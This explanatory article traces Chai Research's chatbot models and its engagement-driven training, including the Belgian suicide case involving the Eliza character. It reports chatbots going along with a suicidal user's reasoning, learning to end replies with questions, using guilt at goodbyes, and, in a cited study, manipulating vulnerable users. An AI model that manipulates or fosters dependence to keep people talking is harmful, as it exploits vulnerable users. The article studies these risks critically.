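# Chai Research's language models, from fine-tuned GPT-J to in-house systems

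## Which model was behind the Eliza chatbot in 2023?

Chai is a phone app where people text with AI characters, many of them made by other users. The company behind it, Chai Research, is based in Palo Alto, California. Its founder, William Beauchamp, studied economics at Cambridge and ran a trading firm before he turned to language models. According to a company press release published in the Observer-Reporter as *CHAI* (2025), he and his sister started building the app in Cambridge, England, in 2020. By March 2023, Thomas Rialan was also speaking for the company as a co-founder.

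Beauchamp described the app's beginnings on the technology podcast Latent Space, in *Outlasting Noam Shazeer* (2025). His first bots, which fetched the news or suggested recipes, found no audience. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day he saw about 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes on the app. He decided that people wanted conversation more than information. He was also poor at guessing which characters they would like, so he gave users the tools to make their own. The app ran on GPT-J, an open language model, and users created a bot by supplying a name, a picture and a prompt (a written instruction to the model).

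### One model, many characters

A language model receives some text and generates what is likely to come next, a word or part of a word at a time. A character on Chai is largely a piece of text that the model receives before the conversation. Chloe Xiang's article for Vice's Motherboard, *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), explained that a character's maker can write the first message, list facts for the bot to remember and add a prompt. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), by Chai researchers Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, also mentions keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", which influence the replies. The same model can write as a goth friend or a possessive girlfriend, depending on the description it receives.

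In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (March 2023), Chai researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues distinguish a chatbot, which is the underlying system, from a character, which is that system prompted to respond as someone in particular. Eliza was the app's default character.

GPT-J 6B has about six billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Members of EleutherAI built GPT-J, and the group released it in 2021. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Anyone can download GPT-J's parameters, run the model and change it.

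GPT-J is a base model, which means that its developers trained it on a large body of general text and did not adapt it to any particular use. The usual next step is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts so that its output resembles them. *GPT-J 6B*, the model card (the description that accompanies a published model) on Hugging Face, warns that GPT-J may generate harmful or offensive text. It says the developers do not intend the model for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation.

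### The Belgian case

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, the account of a widow it called Claire. Her husband, "Pierre", was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. She said he had grown more and more anxious about the climate over about two years and had withdrawn from his family. He talked with Eliza constantly in the last six weeks of his life, and Claire learned what the conversations contained only after he had died by suicide. The newspaper's staff also read them and found that the bot almost always went along with his reasoning and did nothing to deter him. Claire is convinced that he would be alive without these exchanges, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally agreed. Pierre had also been through a difficult period a year earlier, before he found the app. Claire had urged him to go to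 an emergency department then, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. The case that the chatbot contributed to his death therefore rests on the transcripts and the judgement of two people who knew him.

### What the press said about the model

Early coverage was inconsistent about the software, sometimes within a single article. An English translation of La Libre's report mentions "ChatGPT technology" just below the headline. In a companion interview published the same day, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, Lovens (2023) named GPT-J, which an editor's note described as the open-source alternative to GPT-3. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* gave the same description. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) names ChatGPT in its headline but GPT-J in its text. De Standaard,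 in a reader's translation titled *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), also reported that Chai's bots were based on GPT-J.

Identifying the chatbot's model as ChatGPT was wrong, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's product and runs on OpenAI's own models, while GPT-J came from a different group. The mistake is understandable, since ChatGPT was four months old and dominated the public discussion. Claire's father had first contacted the AI expert Mieke De Ketelaere because he had seen her talk about ChatGPT on television, and the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, mentioned ChatGPT when he responded to the death. The error remains in the OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, which has GPT-J in its summary but a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" in the explanation below it.

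Vice's description of the model was the most widely repeated in English. Vice wrote that Chai had fine-tuned a "bespoke" language model from "an open-source GPT-4 alternative", and Document Journal (2023) repeated the comparison with GPT-4. Later in the article, Vice named GPT-J and called it an alternative to OpenAI's GPT models in general, which is fairer. GPT-J was an alternative in that developers could use it without going through OpenAI, but it was much less capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released two weeks before the story broke and nearly two years after GPT-J. EleutherAI had set out to replicate GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as GPT-J.

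Chai's model was small and, by the standards of early 2023, weak, although the phrase "GPT-4 alternative" suggests that Pierre was talking to something close to the best system of its day. Beauchamp told Latent Space that when the rival service Character.AI appeared, Chai's users complained that Chai's AI was much dumber. He attributed this to the six-billion-parameter model that Chai was then serving. If the conversations did contribute to Pierre's death, they did so without an advanced model.

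Rialan defended EleutherAI, which made GPT-J. "It wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for this tragic story," he told Vice, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the result of Chai's own efforts. He and Beauchamp added that they had fine-tuned the model over multiple iterations and used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the replies people prefer. However, Chai's papers complicate this account of who did the tuning.

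### Who fine-tuned it?

The papers support the Belgian reports about the base model. Lu and colleagues, writing in June 2023, state that all deployed chatbots used GPT-J 6B fine-tuned on novels and literature, and Irvine and colleagues describe the chatbot in their experiments in nearly the same words. All the evidence comes from Chai, and no outsider seems to have examined the model. But the company's accounts are consistent over several years, and it had little to gain by pretending to run a small model.

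In both papers, a footnote at the words "novels and literature" links to lit-6B, a model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The account "hakurei", which is not Chai's, uploaded it no later than the spring of 2022. Its parameter file is listed at 12.1 gigabytes, or about six billion parameters at two bytes each. According to its model card, lit-6B is GPT-J 6B fine-tuned on two gigabytes of light novels (a Japanese genre of short popular fiction), erotica and annotated literature, and is meant to generate novel-like text. The card credits Anthony Mercurio and a person using the name Imperishable_NEET. They thank the TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends computing power to researchers, and do not mention Chai.

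Yet when Irvine and colleagues compare their chatbot with Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J, they call theirs "our own fine-tuned GPT-J chatbot". They may only have meant the one they had been using up to that point in the paper. Or Chai's staff may have trained a separate model on similar books and linked to lit-6B as the nearest public equivalent. Irvine and colleagues report that training on ordinary conversational data led to bland replies and that literature worked better, which sounds like first-hand experience and gives this second explanation some support. However, the link to lit-6B appears where researchers normally identify the model they used. The paper also links to Chai's Hugging Face account, ChaiML, for its models and code, so the company had an obvious place to publish a literature model if it had made one.

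Chai may also have started from lit-6B and trained it further, but its statements about this are hard to reconcile. Lu and colleagues write that Chai frequently retrained the base model on recent user conversations, with major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, which fits what the founders told Vice. But Irvine and colleagues, writing three months before Lu's paper and with several of the same authors, report that they left the chatbot's parameters unchanged and had a second model choose the most promising of several candidate replies. They list fine-tuning the chatbot itself on new conversations as future work.

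Both accounts can be true if the retraining began in the spring of 2023, or if Irvine and colleagues described only their experimental setup. But if the March paper also describes the system ordinary users were chatting with at the time, much of Chai's work on engagement was separate from the model that wrote the replies.

"Fine-tuned by Chai" reasonably describes the whole service, which Chai assembled, steered and sold, but the evidence doesn't show that Chai fine-tuned the model that wrote Eliza's lines. The only fine-tuning with a clear public record is that of lit-6B, and other people did it. Rialan's phrase "all the optimisation" therefore attributes too much to Chai, because the step from general text to emotional fiction and erotica was probably not Chai's work, and it surely affected how the characters talked. This doesn't make the makers of lit-6B responsible for the app, since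 they offered a tool for writing stories and Chai used it to run characters for people to befriend.

The fiction training is also relevant to a suspicion De Ketelaere voiced in the interview with Lovens. She had read the conversations and concluded that a person was amusing himself with Pierre through the bot, because phrases such as "Oh, God no…" and "Work sucks" seemed so unlike a normal chatbot. She believed that the makers of characters could paste in human dialogue, and she pointed out that nobody knew what data the model had learned from. The lit-6B card partly answers that question. A model trained on two gigabytes of popular fiction will produce exclamations and small talk unprompted, because characters in novels speak like that. Her theory is possible, but the phrases she cites are poor evidence for it.

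### The version Pierre used

No published source identifies the exact version of the model in Pierre's conversations. Claire chose not to disclose the date of his death, but La Libre placed it a few weeks before its report, so his six weeks of conversations probably fell in the first months of 2023. Chai made a major update in March of that year, and Lu and colleagues do not describe what changed. The company was also running experiments on live users, and in at least one, some people received replies from Pygmalion instead of the usual model. La Libre did not specify which Eliza character Pierre had chosen, and Vice found several that users had made, with different personalities, besides the default one. The version of the model could not normally be determined from Pierre's saved copies of the conversations. Chai may be able to identify it, since the company stores every conversation on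 a private server, according to Lu and colleagues.

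## How did Chai train its models to keep people talking?

Chai also used the conversations on its server to train its models. In a March 2023 paper, Irvine and colleagues describe a three-stage system designed to keep users coming back. The first stage is a model that writes entertaining replies. The second is a much smaller model, trained on users' behaviour to predict which replies will hold their attention. In the third stage, the first model drafts several answers to each message, and the smaller model picks the one the user receives.

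The model that wrote the replies was GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned on fiction. Irvine and colleagues found that training it on ordinary conversations made it blander than training it on literature did, but they give no figures or explanation. A likely reason is that most everyday conversation is dull to read, so a model that learns to predict it becomes dull too. Novels and screenplays also contain plenty of dialogue, but their writers meant it to keep an audience interested.

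### Learning from what users do

The smaller model, the reward model, is trained on examples of good and bad replies. For InstructGPT, the system that Chai's researchers took as their template, OpenAI had paid people to rank replies. Irvine and colleagues considered this too slow and expensive. In a blog post about the paper, Chai Research added that such rankings would be inaccurate, because it is harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is correct.

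Chai trained its models on its customers' behaviour. People on the app can regenerate a reply they dislike, edit it, rate it from one to four stars, or stop writing. According to Chai Research, the app was serving over 70 million replies a day, of which users regenerated about 20%, edited 3% and rated 1%. Conversations averaged about 11 replies, so the company also recorded some six million endings a day.

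The researchers wanted to improve two things. One was mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of messages that a user sends in a session:

MCL = (total user messages in all sessions) ÷ (number of sessions)

Irvine and colleagues left out conversations of more than 100 messages when calculating mean conversation length. Half of the 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022 had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000, and a few of those can raise the average sharply. The cut-off makes statistical sense, but it also removes the longest conversations, where one would look first for signs of dependence.

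The other measure was 30-day retention, the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric". Because retention takes a month to measure, and a bad model can annoy a whole group of users in the meantime, the company used conversation length as a quick substitute.

To train the reward model, Irvine and colleagues labelled each past reply 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging). Under their main labelling rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages, K, after it. They assumed that the last few replies before a user left were the ones that lost the user's interest.

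In a conversation with six replies and K = 2, the first four replies get a 1 because the user sent at least two more messages after each of them. The last two get a 0 because the user sent only one message after the fifth reply and none after the sixth. (The formula in the paper puts the fifth reply in both groups, but the surrounding explanation makes clear that it gets a 0.) Another rule ignores the conversation's length and gives a 0 to every reply that the user regenerated. The researchers also combined the two rules, giving a 1 only to replies that passed both.

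These labels are crude because people can leave for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as dinner being ready or having used up the 70 messages a day that the app then allowed non-paying users. Over millions of conversations, these reasons affect good and bad replies about equally. But some replies give the user a good reason to stop, such as advice to go to bed or call a friend, and they get a 0 if the user follows the advice.

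The reward model itself was a version of GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model, which the researchers adapted to produce a score instead of text. For each reply it estimates

R = P(engaging | reply, history)

which is the probability that the reply deserves a 1, given its wording and the conversation so far. The history was short. In most of the experiments the model received only the last 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and doubling that brought no benefit.

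### Choosing among four replies

GPT-J picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same message in many ways. Best-of-N sampling takes advantage of this. The system generates N candidate replies, scores them all and sends the best:

chosen reply = the r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N} with the highest R(r)

Chai's researchers mostly used N = 4. Suppose that a user writes late at night that work was awful. The replies and scores in this example are invented:

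| Candidate reply | R |
|---|---|
| "That sounds hard." | 0.46 |
| "Everyone has bad days." | 0.31 |
| "Oh no. What did your boss do this time?" | 0.82 |
| "You sound tired. Get some sleep." | 0.17 |

The system sends the question about the boss and discards the rest. GPT-J's parameters don't change, so the method can only choose among replies that GPT-J would already generate. This limits how far it can change a character's behaviour.

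Irvine and colleagues found that going from four candidate replies to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and going to sixteen by 13.6%. But each doubling also doubles the computation needed for a reply, and users dislike waiting. Adding an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a delay of two seconds shortened them by 6.1%. The researchers stayed with four candidates. By early 2025, Beauchamp told Latent Space, Chai was generating 16. He said this was why replies on Chai appear all at once and not word by word, since the reward model has to score complete replies.

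### What the experiments found

The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of what the user did next. Irvine and colleagues then ran A/B tests on the live app, randomly assigning users to a chatbot with a reward model or to the same chatbot without one. Most tests lasted about twelve hours and compared conversation length. If a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a longer test with at least 10,000 new users in each group and recorded who was still using the app over the next 30 days. This is a strong design because random groups of that size should differ little except in the replies they receive.

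The most informative test compared three small reward models over 30 days. They differed only in what they had learned to predict. The figures show the change relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
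| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which reports an increase in conversation length of up to 70% that "translates to" over 30% more retention. The version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 16.8% in this test. Its lead over the version that predicted regeneration alone is within the margins of error, so the benefit of combining the labels is less certain than the benefit of using regeneration at all.

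The two measures may have diverged because predicting that a conversation will continue only means predicting that the user will send another message, for whatever reason. Users may write back because they are delighted, want to correct a mistake or want to win an argument. Regenerating a reply is a more direct sign of what the user thinks of its quality. Someone who gets good replies may also finish a story in fewer messages and return the next day for another. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since all three reward models reduced the rate of regeneration by about the same amount, 8 to 9%. If avoiding bad replies fully explained the difference, their effects on retention should have been similar too.

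Later research shows that people can keep talking without enjoying it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages when the bot answered with a polite farewell, and 3.6 when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. Curiosity drove much of this effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that pushier farewells produced, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a final experiment, such tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. Training only for longer conversations could therefore drive customers away.

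In Chai's tests, using ten times as much training data added 11.4 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5.0. This favours companies with many users, who produce the data for free. Adding a reward model also mattered more than changing the model that writes the replies. A reward model about one-fiftieth the size of GPT-J lengthened conversations by 36.9%, whereas replacing Chai's usual model with Pygmalion, without a reward model, lengthened them by 16.4%.

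That comparison gives some support to Rialan's claim that Chai's own work had made its characters engaging, even if others fine-tuned the model that generated their replies. Chai Research describes best-of-N sampling as a technique for production, so a reward model may well have selected some of Eliza's replies to Pierre.

The paper gives only relative changes, so a 30% rise in retention could mean that 13% of users stayed instead of 10%, or 2.6% instead of 2%. The text is also unfinished. It gives the benefit of setting K to 2 as "X%" and one margin of error as "±X%", and it still contains a note in bold to add a line explaining a result. None of this affects the 30-day figures directly, but it suggests that nobody checked the paper closely before publication.

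Outsiders can't repeat the tests without access to the app. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University has turned to court documents because researchers elsewhere have so little chatbot data. Irvine and colleagues did announce the release of their anonymised conversations and labels, which would let others train a similar reward model but not measure its effect on retention.

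The most serious omission is that Chai recorded nothing about how its users were doing. The labels and outcomes in its experiments don't show whether people returned because the app was fun or because they couldn't stop.

### Enjoyment or dependence?

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. This is a reasonable starting point, and most businesses judge their products similarly. Beauchamp went further, telling Latent Space that you can't trick consumers, because anyone bored with Chai can switch to Character.AI, and people won't talk for 90 minutes (his figure for a typical session) to something that doesn't satisfy them. He also saw something "intrinsically healthy" in interacting with an AI, compared with passively watching TikTok, and mentioned users who said it had helped them with depression or an eating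 disorder.

The argument about switching works for someone who wants entertainment, but it is much weaker for someone attached to a particular character, who can't take that character to a rival app. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) says that changes to a companion platform can cause genuine grief, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users move freely between interchangeable products. When success is measured by retention, attached users count as successes, and so would six weeks of constant conversation like Pierre's with Eliza.

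Chai's data also give a small reason to doubt that longer conversations mean more enjoyment. Star ratings are the paper's most direct evidence of enjoyment, but a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error twice as large. This result isn't decisive, because 84% of ratings were four stars, which left the reward model little contrast to learn from.

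In MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025), a podcast episode that Chai sponsored to attract engineers, the company's staff discussed one way training for engagement goes wrong. According to a published summary of the episode, a model trained to maximise engagement starts to end every message with a question, which exploits people's instinct to answer. A separate, machine-generated summary lists repetitive questioning among the predictable habits that bored users and that Chai tried to counter by blending several models. The hosts disclosed that some of their discussion of possible negatives was cut, so the company may have said more than listeners heard.

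A stream of questions is a minor nuisance, but nobody at Chai had to design it. The models learned in training to ask questions because people reflexively answer them. Beauchamp could fairly argue that users got bored with the questions, and that measuring retention is a good way to catch such tricks. But it would not catch a habit that makes people more attached, since attachment raises retention.

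In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a safety-tuned chatbot on approval from simulated users, some of whom liked it when the chatbot encouraged drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to give that encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filters reduced the problem in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

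Williams and colleagues cite Chai's paper as an example of companies training on real users' behaviour. In their own experiments, other language models played the users and the training changed the chatbot's parameters, whereas Chai's method in the March paper only selected from four drafts. Their results are therefore weak evidence about Eliza, but they are a warning about where this approach can lead, and are more relevant to Chai's later models, which it trained with reinforcement learning.

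De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps, including Chai, by saying goodbye to characters 200 times on each and looking for replies that used guilt, pressure or temptation to make the user stay. Such replies followed 13.5% of farewells on Chai, compared with 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika and 59% on PolyBuzz. Only Flourish, a wellness app, had none. Years of optimising for retention had evidently not made Chai's characters unusually prone to this. But the test conversations were only four exchanges long and GPT-4o played the user, so the audit can't show how a character treats someone who has confided in it for weeks.

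Companion chatbots may also create some of the demand they satisfy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who talked to a more relationship-seeking AI became 5.8 percentage points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Those who felt more distress at parting from the AI were also more interested. If this happens on Chai, retention partly measures a need that the app created.

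Still, optimising for retention isn't always reckless. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the makers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, choose its instructions according to how many users return the next day. They defend this by noting that people who used Ash more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. That is only a correlation, and people who are getting better may be more willing to return. But Ash's makers at least have a measure of health to compare with retention. They also have clinicians review each new version and reject those that do worse on tests of safety or flattery. Chai's paper reports no comparable health measure or review process.

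Opinion outside the industry is mostly critical. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) treats attachment as a predictable result of optimising for warmth and continued use, and argues that companies should answer for foreseeable harms, intended or not. *AI Companions* (2026), a report Linthicum wrote with six colleagues after a workshop at Stanford, calls on companies to resist the incentive to maximise engagement, but treats the overall effect of AI companions as an open question.

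Chai could have helped answer this question, because it was already following random groups of 10,000 people for a month. A short survey about loneliness or sleep would have shown whether the version that kept the most users also left them better or worse off. Other developers have since built such checks into their systems. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot whose training rewards signs of therapeutic progress as well as retention. Its developers would have halted the experiment if users' distress had risen. In November 2026, Chai Research's *AI Post Training* page still summed up the company's work on its models as "optimizing for user retention".

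## How did Chai move to larger models, and what does "in-house" mean?

By late 2026 Chai had gone from GPT-J's six billion parameters to experiments on a model with 1.6 trillion. The company calls many of its models "in-house" or "proprietary", which could mean that it trained them from scratch or that it post-trained existing models. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and requires an enormous amount of general text. Post-training changes how an existing model writes, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It costs far less, and most of the finished model's knowledge comes from the work of whoever trained the base model.

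### The first in-house models

*Strategic Round II*, a Chai Research web page about the company's growth, has a dated timeline of the app's models but doesn't name the base models. Chai dates its first in-house model, with six billion parameters, to February 2023 and credits it with a 10% rise in engagement. Elsewhere, the company writes that it has served proprietary models since 2022. These early models were probably not trained from scratch, since the company's papers from March and June 2023 describe the chatbot as a fine-tuned GPT-J.

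In April 2023, according to the timeline, Chai moved to a 13-billion-parameter model and gained another 10%. The company writes that it "re-trained our LLM from scratch", but doesn't explain what text it used or what the training cost. Chai was then renting its processors on demand, and Chai Research's *CHAIVERSE* (2024), a white paper, calls training large models "a prohibitively expensive task". More likely, Chai repeated its fine-tuning from the beginning on a larger open model. The date is also doubtful, because in June 2023 Chai's researchers still wrote that every deployed chatbot used GPT-J 6B.

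According to the timeline, Chai added reinforcement learning to the app in May 2023. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the model writes replies, the replies are scored, and the model's parameters are adjusted in small steps to make high-scoring replies more likely. The stated aim was to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". Best-of-N sampling had pursued that aim only by choosing among finished replies, whereas PPO changed the model that wrote them.

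### Three small models taking turns

In November 2023 Chai deployed a cheaper alternative to one big model and called it blending. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a blend of three models in *Blending Is All You Need*. Pygmalion 6B was the fine-tuned GPT-J that Chai had already tried on its users. Vicuna 13B came from LMSYS, an academic group that had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA. The third was Chai's own 6B model. All three had further training on conversations, and a reward model chose among their drafts.

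Chai's own 6B model probably derives from Pygmalion. Lu and colleagues don't name its base model, but they link to a Hugging Face file whose name contains "sft_pyg". "Sft" usually stands for supervised fine-tuning, and "pyg" most likely stands for Pygmalion. Chai had a good reason to start with Pygmalion, which had beaten its usual model in the earlier tests. But "pyg" might instead mean that Chai used Pygmalion's training data. The file name is the only evidence for either reading.

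The blending procedure is very simple. Each time the user sends a message, the system:

1. picks one of the three models at random, each with a probability of one third;
2. gives that model the whole conversation, including replies that the other models wrote;
3. sends the user that model's reply, then waits for the next message.

In mathematical terms, the blend draws each reply from the average of the models' probabilities:

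P(reply | conversation) = (1/N) × [P₁(reply | conversation) + … + P_N(reply | conversation)]

Calculating this average directly would mean running every model for every reply. Generating each reply with one randomly chosen model gives the same distribution of replies and requires running only that model.

The user sees a single character, but the chance that one model writes all of its first ten replies is 1 in 19,683. Lu and colleagues argue that the models "collaborate". The models' parameters stay fixed during a chat, but each model continues the text it receives, so a witty line from Vicuna can make Pygmalion's next reply wittier. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that people enjoy variety.

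### Did the blend beat ChatGPT?

Lu and colleagues gave separate groups of new users the blend, one of its three parts, or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and followed them for 30 days. They measured engagement as the share of a group that was active around a given time, so people who had left the app counted as inactive. They divided each group's engagement by that of the Pygmalion group and fitted a line to the ratio r over time t:

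log r(t) = Δα + Δγ × log t

Here Δα describes the difference at the start and Δγ how it changes afterwards. The last column compares the computation needed for a reply.

| System | Δα | Δγ | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion 6B (baseline) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Chai's own 6B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Blend of the three | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 29.2 |

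The engagement figures can rank the systems but can't show how large the differences are. With the blend's values and t = 20 days, the formula implies that the blend's users are almost 3,000 times as engaged as Pygmalion's, which is absurd. The researchers presumably rescaled the numbers without explaining how.

The compute figures are calculated from the parameter counts. Only one model writes each reply, so the blend uses an average of (6 + 6 + 13) ÷ 3 = 8.3 billion parameters, or 8.3 ÷ 6 = 1.4 times the compute of a 6-billion-parameter model. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 175 ÷ 6 = 29.2, but 175 billion is the size of the older GPT-3, and OpenAI had not published a size for GPT-3.5. The calculation also ignores the extra drafts that the reward model needs. With four drafts per reply, the blend's figure would be 5.6, still about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-3.5 writing one draft.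 The blend also has to keep all three models in memory, a total of 25 billion parameters.

The paper's abstract presents the result as small models rivalling or surpassing ChatGPT. Chai compared the blend with Davinci, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI offered to developers, and GPT-4 had been available for eight months when Chai deployed the blend. Lu and colleagues mention a reward model and extra training on conversations for the small models, but not for GPT-3.5. A reward model alone had made a large difference in Chai's earlier experiments, so it may explain part of the blend's lead. It can't explain all of it, because each small model had the same advantages and still trailed GPT-3.5 in engagement on its own.

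Comparing the blend with its component models is fairer. Users preferred the blend to any of the three mediocre models in it, and it used less computation per reply than Vicuna alone. Vicuna began well behind the blend in retention but lost users more slowly, and the researchers estimated that it would catch up after about a year.

The reporting is careless in places. Lu and colleagues give the group size as 5,000 under one chart and at least 10,000 in the text, and they date the same results to both day 20 and day 30. More importantly, the experiment measured engagement on Chai and didn't test general abilities, such as whether the blend could answer a factual question or solve a problem.

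Chai Research (2025) later made a similar claim on even weaker grounds, announcing in June 2025 that it had outperformed ChatGPT and citing the 196% more time its users spent in the app. Many people open ChatGPT for an answer and leave when they have it, so the figure mostly reflects the apps' different purposes.

### Models from outside developers

Outside developers made two of the three models in the blend, and Chai wanted many more outside models. In April 2023 it had launched Chaiverse, a platform where developers submit models fine-tuned on data of their choice. By January 2024 they had submitted 1,211 models, mostly with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

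Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai tests a submitted model by hosting it, showing app users two replies from different models and asking which is better. About 5,000 replies are enough to give the model a score on Elo, a rating system from chess. He called the bottom 80% of submissions useless. Chai tests its own models the same way, which cut the wait for a result from 30 days to about three hours.

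A quick vote on one reply doesn't measure whether a person comes back next month. Beauchamp acknowledged part of this problem, saying he could make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear.

In its white paper, Chai Research reported that its in-house models achieved 20% more engagement on day 30 than GPT-3.5, and that a combination of the best Chaiverse models beat the in-house ones by a further 40%. The combined gain over GPT-3.5 is 68% (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). By these figures, the larger step came from outside developers' models, but Chai Research credits the whole 68% to "their in-house models" in the answer where it dates its proprietary models to 2022.

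Those models then became the app's default. Chai Research announced in an undated blog post, *Introducing*, that a 65-billion-parameter model, "directly obtained through community crowdsourcing", was serving all its users. It replaced Chai V7, which had 52 billion parameters. Both sizes are multiples of 13 billion, so these were probably blends of five and four 13-billion-parameter models, respectively. Chai reported gains of 32% in intelligence and 47% in creativity but did not explain how it measured either.

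Chai also tried to improve on choosing models at random. Lu and colleagues had proposed training a classifier to pick the best model for each reply, and according to Chai's blog post, such a "controller" increased engagement by over 20%. But in January 2025 Beauchamp told Latent Space that predicting the best model was expensive and brought little improvement. He preferred to send half the requests to a smart model and half to a funny one.

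### From 24 to 235 billion parameters

According to Chai's timeline, ten models with 24 billion parameters each joined the production blend in October 2024. Chai Research's *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT*, a funding announcement, reports that this blend got over 60% more engagement than GPT-4o but gives no details of the test. Chai doesn't name the base model for these ten. The French company Mistral has an open model of the same size, which Chai had tested by May 2025, but Mistral released it three months after the date in Chai's timeline.

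By then Chai was training its models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which it had adopted in March 2024. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, so it doesn't need the reward model that PPO uses to score new replies during training. The company reported 20% more engagement and had applied DPO to all its blends by August.

On 30 May 2025 Chai Research issued a press release announcing a 32-billion-parameter model, which it described as a move from blending to "a native foundational model trained specifically for social interactions". An earlier release suggests that the model was built on an existing one, although the phrase "native foundational model" implies training from scratch. *CHAI Pushes the Frontier of Social AI with Cutting-Edge LLM Research* (2025), dated 6 May, reports that Chai researcher Nischay Dhankhar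 had fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuned Qwen model beat a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-27B on 10,000 records of users' preferences, despite starting from a weaker base.

Qwen is probably the base of the "native" model, given the matching size and the 24-day gap, but Chai has not confirmed this. It is also unclear how widely Chai used the model. The announcement mentions a boost to engagement but doesn't plainly state that the model served users, and the company's timeline omits the model.

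Chai continued to blend models. In December 2025, it added two models labeled "235B A22B" to its production blend and reported 25% more screen time and revenue. These mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. Only 22 billion of the 235 billion parameters are active at a time, so each model takes much less computation to run than its size implies. The label matches Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba had released that April.

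### Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro

In November 2026, Chai Research's news page listed a project to post-train DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NVIDIA's developer page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, this is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Chai lists GRPO, GSPO and DAPO as the project's reinforcement-learning methods.

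In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same message, and each receives a score R. The method then calculates how far each score lies from the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of R) ÷ standard deviation of R

Training makes replies with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The four invented replies to the user who had an awful day at work scored 0.46, 0.31, 0.82 and 0.17, an average of 0.44. The question about the boss (0.82) gets an A of 1.6, and the advice to get some sleep (0.17) gets −1.1. Best-of-N sampling would only discard that advice, whereas GRPO makes the model less likely to write it. PPO normally uses an extra model to estimate the expected score. GRPO doesn't need one because it uses the group's average instead.

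Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) and DAPO are variants of GRPO, which keeps training stable by limiting how much one update can change the probability of each token. GSPO applies the limit to the whole reply. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, where a small update can send the same token to different sub-networks. *Lecture 5* of the RLHF Book's post-training course describes DAPO as a version of GRPO with a looser limit, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise more in each update. DAPO also skips groups in which every reply gets the same score, since they provide no contrast to learn from.

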